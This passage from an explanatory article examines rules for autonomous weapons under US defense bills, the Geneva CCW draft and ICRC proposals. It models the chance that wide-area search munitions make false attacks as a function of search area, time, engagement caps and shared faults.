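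The fail-safe in the same text must allow manual control when a system is degraded, jammed or spoofed. This could work for a drone with spoofed satellite navigation and a working radio. If the enemy has jammed the radio, nobody can take manual control of a drone in flight. A better fail-safe for that case would automatically block further attacks and start self-neutralization, but the provisions Liang describes do not include one. They also set no limit of their own on area, duration or number of attacks.

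The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. The House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would order a revision of the directive with "risk-informed requirements" for approval, testing, human involvement and operational use. It would also require rapid revalidation, a quick check that a changed system still works, which would help when makers update software during a war.

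A vote to begin considering the Senate bill failed 50 to 46 on July 14 (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). Such votes normally need 60 in favor. The Senate was still dealing with the motion to take up the bill on July 27, so neither chamber's provisions on autonomous weapons were law by then.

### The Geneva draft of December 2025

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols include the 1996 rules on mines. A group of government experts has been working on the elements of a possible agreement. It decides by consensus, so any participating government can block a text.

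A draft from December 2025 covered all four conditions of the fire gate, with limits on the types of target, the duration, the geographic scope and the number of engagements. The directive has no equivalent limit on the number of engagements. The draft also referred to a defined perimeter, which can still be very large, and to military objects only, which would exclude people as a target class.

Under the draft, a weapon could not significantly change the parameters of its own mission. This would rule out software that extends its own search area when it finds no targets. The word "significantly" is open to dispute. If a munition extends a 40-minute window by four minutes to finish tracking a tank, its makers could call the change minor, although the fire gate described earlier would block the attack. Without the word, a munition might break the rule by changing its route in a strong wind.

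The draft also called for timely deactivation "and/or" self-neutralization. An operator can deactivate a munition early only if the radio link works. Self-neutralization doesn't need a radio, but it usually happens only after a preset time or event. Because of the "or", a weapon with only a remote off switch could satisfy the wording and still land armed when the enemy jams the signal. Requiring both would prevent this, but would also rule out munitions without a radio link.

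On September 4, 2026, after nine months of negotiation following the December draft, the experts adopted a text by consensus as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. Any government could insist on weaker wording during those months, so the December draft is good evidence of which limits the negotiators considered but poor evidence of what they all accepted.

On November 21, 2026, the convention's member states decided to draw up an instrument on autonomous weapons, but did not give a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The decision leaves open whether the instrument will be a binding protocol, like the one on mines, or a declaration that governments promise to follow.

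### Where the Red Cross and the main parties stand

In 2021, the Red Cross (ICRC) recommended that governments adopt binding rules prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For other autonomous weapons, it recommended limits on duration, geographic scope, scale and types of target. Targets could, for example, be limited to objects that are "military objectives by nature", such as tanks. This would exclude civilian trucks, which become military objectives only through their use. The ICRC would also limit the situations in which the weapons are used, for instance to places without civilians, and require human supervisors who can intervene and deactivate the weapons in time.

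| | Directive, 2012 | Directive, 2023 | Geneva draft, December 2025 | ICRC recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | As commander and operator intend | As commander and operator intend | Limited duration | Limited duration |
| Area | No rule | As commander and operator intend | Limited scope, defined perimeter | Limited scope |
| Targets | No class forbidden | No class forbidden | Military objects only | Military objects by nature, for example; never people |
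| Number of attacks | No rule | No rule | Limited | Limited scale |
| If the weapon cannot stay within its limits | End engagement or ask operator | End engagement or ask operator | Deactivation and/or self-neutralization | Human intervention and deactivation |

The US government has long argued in Geneva that the law of war already governs autonomous weapons and that a new treaty is unnecessary. It prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment", the directive's phrase, to "meaningful human control". A commander can exercise judgment by choosing the area and target class before launch, even with no control over the munition afterward. The United States also argues that autonomy can protect civilians. In a 2018 working paper for the talks, it cited automatic self-destruct, self-deactivation and self-neutralization as examples of this, though its directive requires none of them.

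Russia also considers existing law sufficient and opposes a binding agreement. It accepts that people must keep control of these weapons but wants each state to decide how. It wants the discussion to stay in the Geneva group, where it can block a decision.

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control. It calls reducing people to sensor data "digital dehumanization". It believes limits on area and time would make other weapons easier to control, but could not make a machine's decision to kill a person acceptable.

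In November 2025, a United Nations General Assembly committee voted 156 to 5 for a resolution that encouraged progress toward negotiations. The United States and Russia were among the five. A large majority could negotiate a treaty outside the Geneva convention without needing consensus, as governments did for cluster munitions in 2008. The treaty would bind only the countries that joined it, and neither the United States nor Russia has joined the cluster munitions treaty.

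Part of the disagreement is about whether the general law of war is specific enough. It requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, but it sets no maximum search time or area. A good argument against adding one is that a safe search time depends on how often civilians enter the area, so a single worldwide limit would be too long for a busy road or needlessly short for a remote desert.

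This argument is much weaker for self-neutralization. The share of munitions that fail to neutralize themselves depends on their design, their age and the conditions where they land, but hardly at all on how many people live nearby. Governments can therefore set a maximum failure rate without knowing where an army will use the weapon. They did so for scatterable anti-personnel mines in a 1996 protocol to the same convention, and both the United States and Russia later joined the protocol.

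## How far the limits bound harm

The safe size of a search area varies from place to place, but engineers can estimate the danger in any one place. In the early 2000s, researchers at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, a military graduate school, worked out equations for munitions that search a wide area and destroy themselves in their first attack. They mainly wanted to know how often such a munition would reach a real target, but the same equations give the chance that it attacks something else.

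### False attacks per square kilometer

Jacques (2002), in *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*, starts with the rate of false attacks. This combines the number of objects that could fool the recognition software with how often each one does:

**f = look-alikes per square kilometer × chance of mistaking each one for a target**

If an area contains two civilian vehicles per square kilometer and the software mistakes one in 200 for a tank, f is 0.01. A weapon with unlimited warheads would average one false attack per 100 square kilometers searched.

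A munition with one warhead can make only one attack, so the question is how likely that attack is to be false. Imagine the search as a series of small strips of 0.1 square kilometers, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of a false attack. A search of 20 square kilometers has 200 strips. The chance of getting through all of them without an error is 0.999 multiplied by itself 200 times, or 82 percent, which leaves an 18 percent chance of a false attack. In general, for a search of A square kilometers that contain no real targets:

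**chance of a false attack = 1 − e^(−fA)**

Over 10 square kilometers the chance is 9.5 percent, so halving the area nearly halves the risk. The reduction is this large only while the risk is fairly small. Over 400 square kilometers the chance is 98 percent, and over 200 it is still 86 percent.

The rate of false attacks depends on the target and its surroundings. Jacques contrasts a Scud missile launcher in the desert, which few other objects resemble, with a command van near a highway intersection, where there are many other vans. Suppose the rates are 0.001 false attacks per square kilometer in the desert and 0.05 at the intersection. A search of 20 square kilometers then has a 2 percent chance of ending in a false attack in the desert and 63 percent at the intersection. To keep the chance below 5 percent, an operator could permit a search of about 51 square kilometers of desert but only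 one square kilometer around the intersection.

LOCAAS, the canceled American munition, would have needed a very low rate of false attacks because it could search a large area. Former deputy defense secretary Robert Work's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (CNAS, 2021) puts that area at 62 square miles, or about 160 square kilometers. At a rate of 0.01 false attacks per square kilometer, a search of the whole area without meeting a real target has an 80 percent chance of ending in a false attack. To reduce that chance to 1 percent, the software could make only one false attack per 16,000 square kilometers. CNAS reports that the munition tested successfully, but Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high, especially with a larger area or a longer search.

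### Why an area without targets is more dangerous

Real targets lower the chance of a false attack, because a munition that dives at a tank has no warhead left for a bus. Let g be the number of real targets per square kilometer that the munition would recognize and attack. With one tank per ten square kilometers and software that recognizes 90 percent of tanks, g is 0.09. Kish, Jacques and Pachter (2005), in *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, derive the chances when both tanks and look-alikes are scattered at random. In the notation used here, their result is:

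**chance of a false attack = f ÷ (f + g) × (1 − e^(−(f + g)A))**

The expression in the large brackets is the chance that the munition attacks anything at all, and the fraction in front is the share of those attacks that are false. For a search of 20 square kilometers with f at 0.01:

| Real targets attacked per km² (g) | False attack | Attack on a real target | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 0% | 82% |
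| 0.01 | 16% | 16% | 67% |
| 0.09 | 8.6% | 78% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 98% | under 0.1% |

The presence of targets also limits the risk of a false attack. If g is 0.09, the chance never exceeds 10 percent, however far the munition flies, because nine out of ten first attacks are on tanks. If there are no targets, the chance keeps rising toward 100 percent as the munition flies farther.

If the tanks drive away while the munition is on its way, the risk therefore rises from 8.6 to 18 percent, even though the permitted area, the software and the civilian traffic are the same. The risk also rises within a salvo, because the first munitions destroy tanks and the rest search an area with fewer tanks and just as many tractors. Cheap munitions make it tempting to launch a few in case the enemy is there, and the risk from each munition is highest in such launches.

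The 8.6 percent doesn't include people who live next to the tanks. In a village where soldiers have parked tanks between houses, having more real targets makes a false attack less likely, but attacks on those targets may kill more civilians.

### When a longer search adds risk

A munition that flies at 30 meters per second and scans a strip 500 meters wide covers 54 square kilometers in an hour. If it never scans the same ground twice and the area contains no real targets, a false-attack rate of 0.01 per square kilometer gives a 42 percent chance of a false attack in that hour. Halving the time window lowers that chance to 24 percent.

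If the permitted area is only 5.4 square kilometers, the munition covers it in six minutes and can pass over it ten times in an hour. Whether the extra passes add risk depends on why the software makes mistakes. If glare or an unlucky viewing angle causes them, the errors may be independent from one pass to the next. Ten passes are then as dangerous as one pass over 54 square kilometers, and the risk of a false attack is again 42 percent. But the software may always misidentify certain objects, such as tracked excavators, and always identify the others correctly. In that case the first pass has a 5.3 percent chance of a false attack, and nine more passes over the same parked vehicles add no risk.

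Traffic brings back some of the risk, because new vehicles may arrive between passes. If a fifth of the objects are new on each pass, the munition examines 2.8 times as many objects in ten passes as in one, and the chance of a false attack rises from 5.3 to 14 percent.

Jacques works through an example in which errors are partly independent. The software mistakes three kinds of harmless object for targets 5, 10 and 20 percent of the time. These kinds make up 60, 10 and 30 percent of the look-alikes, so the average error rate is 10 percent. An object that one munition has mistaken for a target probably belongs to the most confusing kind, so a second munition has a 14.5 percent chance of making the same mistake. If the first munition judged the object correctly, the second has a 9.5 percent chance of mistaking it for a target.

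On these figures, ten looks at one object have a 57 percent chance of producing at least one mistake, much closer to the 65 percent for fully independent errors than to the 10 percent for fixed ones. However, Jacques's calculation treats two looks at the same kind of object as independent, whereas two looks at one parked excavator from the same side will probably produce the same result. The real figure for parked vehicles is therefore likely to be lower than 57 percent. A shorter time window helps most clearly when the munition would otherwise search new ground or busy roads.

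The same reasoning applies if two munitions must both label an object a target before either can attack. If their errors were independent and averaged 10 percent, the second munition would stop nine out of ten false attacks. With Jacques's three kinds of object, the second munition repeats 14.5 percent of the first's errors instead of 10 percent, so the check is weaker but still useful. *Investigation of Cooperative Behavior in Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, a 2002 thesis from the same institute, also concludes that such cooperation significantly reduces the rate of false attacks.

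An army would not always want this check. In one set of Jacques's simulations, which assume independent errors, the check raised the chance of destroying the target from 20 to 49 percent when look-alikes caused many false attacks. When look-alikes caused few, it lowered the chance from 72 to 70 percent, because the munitions sometimes disagreed about a real target. The munitions also need a radio link to compare their labels. If both mistake a bus for a target, two warheads hit it.

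### How much evidence the software should demand

Designers can also lower the rate of false attacks by requiring stronger evidence before the software labels an object a target. Kish and colleagues calculate the effect for one target among an average of 25 look-alikes. The setting most likely to succeed attacks the target 54 percent of the time and a look-alike 32 percent of the time. If the mission planner allows at most a 20 percent chance of a false attack, the best setting still attacks the target 48 percent of the time. The chance of a false attack falls by about twice as much as the chance of success, which seems worthwhile for anyone who cares about the people in the other vehicles.

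The 20 percent cap is reliable only if the planner correctly estimates the number of look-alikes. If there are 50, the same setting leads to a false attack 35 percent of the time.

Kish and colleagues also let the setting change during the flight. A false attack early in the search wastes a munition that might still find its target. That chance shrinks as time runs out, so software that aims only to hit the target accepts weaker and weaker evidence. Shortly before the end, the munition in their solution attacks every object it meets, which they call a "go for broke" tactic. Such a munition is most dangerous in the last minutes of its time window, when the operator's information is also oldest.

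In one example, changing the setting during flight improves the chance of attacking the target by at most 3.4 percent. A cap on false attacks makes the best setting vary less. Designers who keep the setting constant therefore lose very little and get software that is easier to verify.

### One warhead, one attack

All the chances above depend on estimates of error rates and traffic, which may be badly wrong. Even if they are, the number of warheads limits the number of false attacks. A munition with one warhead can make at most one, even if its software labels every object in the area a tank.

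In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) defines a weapon's damage potential as the harm it could do before someone corrects it. This depends on the weapon's ammunition and warhead, the type of target, the delay before correction, the speed of attacks and how far the weapon can travel. Scharre compares weapons that could all carry the same radar seeker. If the seeker starts to mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars, a Harpy can attack only one of them, but an autonomous drone with several missiles could go on attacking until it had none left, and might stay in the air for 8 to 24 hours.

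An engagement cap makes little difference unless the software malfunctions. Suppose a drone with eight missiles searches 20 square kilometers that contain no real targets. If it mistakes an average of 0.01 objects per square kilometer for targets, it makes an average of 0.2 false attacks, compared with 0.18 for a munition with one warhead searching the same area. If a faulty software update raises the rate to one per square kilometer, the area contains about 20 objects that the drone would mistake for targets, so it almost certainly fires all eight missiles, while the munition still makes one attack. If the drone had to ask for approval after two attacks, it would stop at two.

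The cap on attacks has to count warheads rather than launches, since a single CBU-105 bomb releases 40 skeet warheads that can each attack something. The cap also doesn't limit deaths directly, because a false attack on a full bus counts the same as one on an empty shed.

A salvo can make at most as many false attacks as it has munitions. If an operator launches 20 munitions, and each searches a different 10 square kilometers containing no real targets, each has a 9.5 percent chance of making a false attack. The salvo would make 1.9 false attacks on average, but it could make as many as 20.

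### Faults that a whole salvo shares

If the munitions' errors are independent, the number of false attacks will usually be close to the average. But an operator who types the wrong coordinates may copy them to all 20 munitions, and a spoofing transmitter may shift all their positions in the same direction. In the extreme case, a single fault either affects every munition or none. The average is the same, but the outcomes are very different:

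| False attacks by 20 munitions | Independent errors | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Chance of none | 14% | 90% |
| Chance of five or more | 3.6% | 9.5% |
| Chance of all 20 | practically zero | 9.5% |

Most real salvos would fall between these columns, because only some errors are shared. Shared errors can have non-technical causes. At harvest time, for example, every munition may encounter more tractors than the planner expected.

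Shared faults are also harder to find in tests, because most salvos have no errors. Suppose an army fires ten test salvos of 20 munitions and sees no false attacks. If errors were independent, the army could be 95 percent confident that the false-attack rate is below about 1.5 percent per munition. But for a fault that affects a whole salvo, the army has run only ten trials, and at the same confidence level the fault could still occur in up to 26 percent of salvos. Testers learn more about such faults by varying the place, the weather and the person who enters the coordinates than by firing more munitions under the same conditions.

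Scharre describes how eight American F-22 fighters, on their first deployment to the Pacific, lost all their onboard computer systems when they crossed the International Date Line. The line's location was well known, but no test had revealed how the software would react to crossing it. A munition that checks its position and the time of day could have the same kind of error, and every copy of its software would contain it.

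In Scharre's view, one person's mistake can kill many people, but thousands of operators are extremely unlikely to make exactly the same mistake at the same time. This is a good argument for human approval if the operators judge independently, but a weaker one if they all look at the same software's label and have learned to trust it. The Patriot crews of 2003 showed this problem. Scharre describes another in the second shootdown, where interference probably created a false missile track and an operator then brought the battery to "ready" without realizing or remembering that it would fire in its automatic mode.

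An operator who launches in stages can limit the damage from a fault that all the munitions share. Scharre notes that every Harpy launch is a separate decision, so the operator can stop launching after a mistake, though it may be impossible to recall munitions already in the air. If a crew launches one munition every five minutes and learns of a false attack an hour after it happens, it will have launched 12 more by then. If it launches five and waits for the results before launching the rest, a shared fault can cause at most five false attacks. Waiting takes time and warns the enemy, so a commander facing a massed attack may be unwilling to wait.

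Small risks also add up over a war. Scharre writes that a 1-in-10,000 chance of hitting friendly forces could produce hundreds of such attacks in a campaign with millions of encounters. Estimates of small risks can also be far off. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates at NASA of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with engineers giving the higher figures and managers the lower ones. NASA lost a second shuttle fewer than 100 missions later, so the engineers were probably closer.

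### The dispute over whether limits are enough

Supporters of autonomous munitions argue that limits make the weapons' effects predictable enough for a commander to take responsibility in advance. CNAS proposes that a person must decide to begin a lawful attack, but that the weapon may then complete it alone within set limits, including limits on area and time. One of its examples is CAPTOR, a mine that the US Navy introduced in 1979. CAPTOR was anchored to the deep ocean floor and released a torpedo when it detected a hostile submarine. Its sonar ignored surface ships, there were no civilian objects at that depth, and friendly submarines would know where the mines were. Because almost nothing else was likely to be misidentified as a hostile submarine, leaving the mine in place for a long time added little risk.

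Critics object that the rules don't confine autonomous weapons to places like the deep sea. A commander could draw a 50-by-50-kilometer box around a city, set a time window of several hours, choose "military truck" as the target class and launch 100 munitions. The limits would allow every attack inside the box during that window on anything the software labels a military truck. The US directive and the Geneva draft of December 2025 set no maximum size for the box. If each munition searched 25 square kilometers with a false-attack rate of 0.05 per square kilometer and found no real military trucks, the salvo would make about 71 false attacks.

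Supporters can answer that the law of war would still forbid such a launch because it would cause excessive harm to civilians. *AI and Autonomy in War*, from the American defense research organization CNA, concludes that common fears about these weapons don't account for the larger process in which armies use force, and that the feared problems pose a low risk to civilians. The Pentagon's decision not to field LOCAAS also shows that commanders can recognize that an area is too large without a set maximum. This is evidence of restraint, but it is a single decision by one country, and an army that is losing a war might decide differently.

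The critics' best reply is that the general law gives a commander no way to tell when a box has become too large. That depends on how many objects in it resemble targets and how often the software mistakes them for targets, and a commander in a hurry may know neither. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, reports that at the Geneva session in March 2026 the ICRC said the text should add specific measures for autonomous weapons as well as restate existing law. The United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. A commander who honestly underestimates the traffic in a box acts in good faith, but the munitions will make just as many false attacks.

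Instead of limiting the area, a rule could limit the risk of a false attack, for example to 1 percent per munition, assuming that no real targets are present. The permitted area would then be larger in a desert than near a town. An army could measure the rate of false detections by flying the seeker over similar ground without a warhead, a kind of test that Jacques recommends for collecting data. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 0.001 per square kilometer, the seeker would have to cover about 3,000 square kilometers without a false detection, which takes 56 hours at 54 square kilometers per hour. Even then, the munition could search only about 10 square kilometers under the 1 percent rule.

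Such a rule would not cover shared faults like wrong coordinates, and the enemy could spoil the estimate with decoys. But it would require someone to write down an expected rate, which investigators could compare with what happened. Neither the directive nor the December draft contains a rule like this.

Some critics would reject even a 1 percent risk, because they object to how the weapon chooses its target. Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016) calls for meaningful human control over individual attacks, which control over a whole area doesn't provide. Westmoreland's *A Blueprint for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) offers a more detailed test, in which operators must know enough to make a real decision, have enough time and attention to make it, and materially affect the outcome.

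An operator who spends an hour drawing a small box around a known radar site could arguably pass all three parts of Westmoreland's test. If the box covers 2,500 square kilometers, the operator may have as much time and as much effect on the outcome, but cannot know what the munitions will encounter. The test therefore gives a reason to limit the area even if one doesn't insist on approval of every attack. Westmoreland acknowledges that the proposals would slow engagement decisions and require costly infrastructure.

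CNAS considers constant supervision impractical. The 40 skeets from one CBU-105 attack within seconds, so supervising each would take 40 operators. CNAS also says that target misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan, and that people made most of those errors. This shows that human approval is far from perfect, but not that software would do better in the same places. The figure also doesn't measure how often people misidentified what they saw.

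### The comparison with unguided weapons

CNAS also warns that if the rules for autonomous weapons are too strict, commanders may use unguided weapons instead and kill more civilians. In the Second World War, half of the bombs that American aircraft dropped on Germany missed their targets by more than 3,300 feet, or about a kilometer, so the US Army Air Forces sent up to 1,000 bombers at a time. By that standard, an average of 1.9 false attacks from 20 munitions looks very good, since about ten of 20 such bombs would have missed by more than a kilometer.

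But a bomb that misses falls on whatever is there, often an empty field, whereas a false attack always hits an object the software has picked out. Suppose each warhead endangers everyone within 50 meters, and each vehicle that the software mistakes for a target carries two people. On farmland with 50 people per square kilometer, the ten stray bombs endanger about four people, and the 1.9 false attacks endanger between four and five. In a town with 5,000 people per square kilometer, the bombs endanger about 390 and the false attacks about 80.

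The munitions' advantage in the town depends on the rate of false attacks staying the same, but a town contains many more vehicles than farmland. If the rate is ten times as high, the 20 munitions make an average of 12.6 false attacks and endanger about 520 people, more than the stray bombs. However, the comparison leaves out the bombs that landed closer and the many more that bombers had to drop to destroy a target. An autonomous munition can therefore be much safer than unguided bombing or about as bad, depending mainly on how many look-alikes are nearby.

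The two weapons also endanger different places. If the bombs' errors follow a bell-shaped distribution, about one bomb in 16 lands more than two kilometers from the target and only one in 512 lands more than three kilometers away, so someone who lives ten kilometers away is in little danger. In a large permitted area, a munition may attack a look-alike ten kilometers from the nearest real target as readily as one beside it, so its commander, unlike the commander of a bombing raid, may not know which neighborhood is in the most danger.

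Critics can also argue that unguided bombing is too low a standard, because modern armies have guided weapons that a person aims at a particular target. These weapons are the fairer comparison when the radio link works, and a small gain in speed is then a weak reason to give up human approval. When jamming has cut the link, the commander may have to choose between an autonomous munition, unguided artillery and no attack. The supporters' argument is strongest in this situation, provided the area is small and contains few objects that the munition could mistake for targets.

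International rules are unlikely to set a maximum area soon. The 128 countries in the Geneva talks will continue their discussions until 2028 after Russia blocked formal negotiations, according to *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026). Until the rules set a limit, each country's commanders and lawyers will mostly decide how large the area can be.
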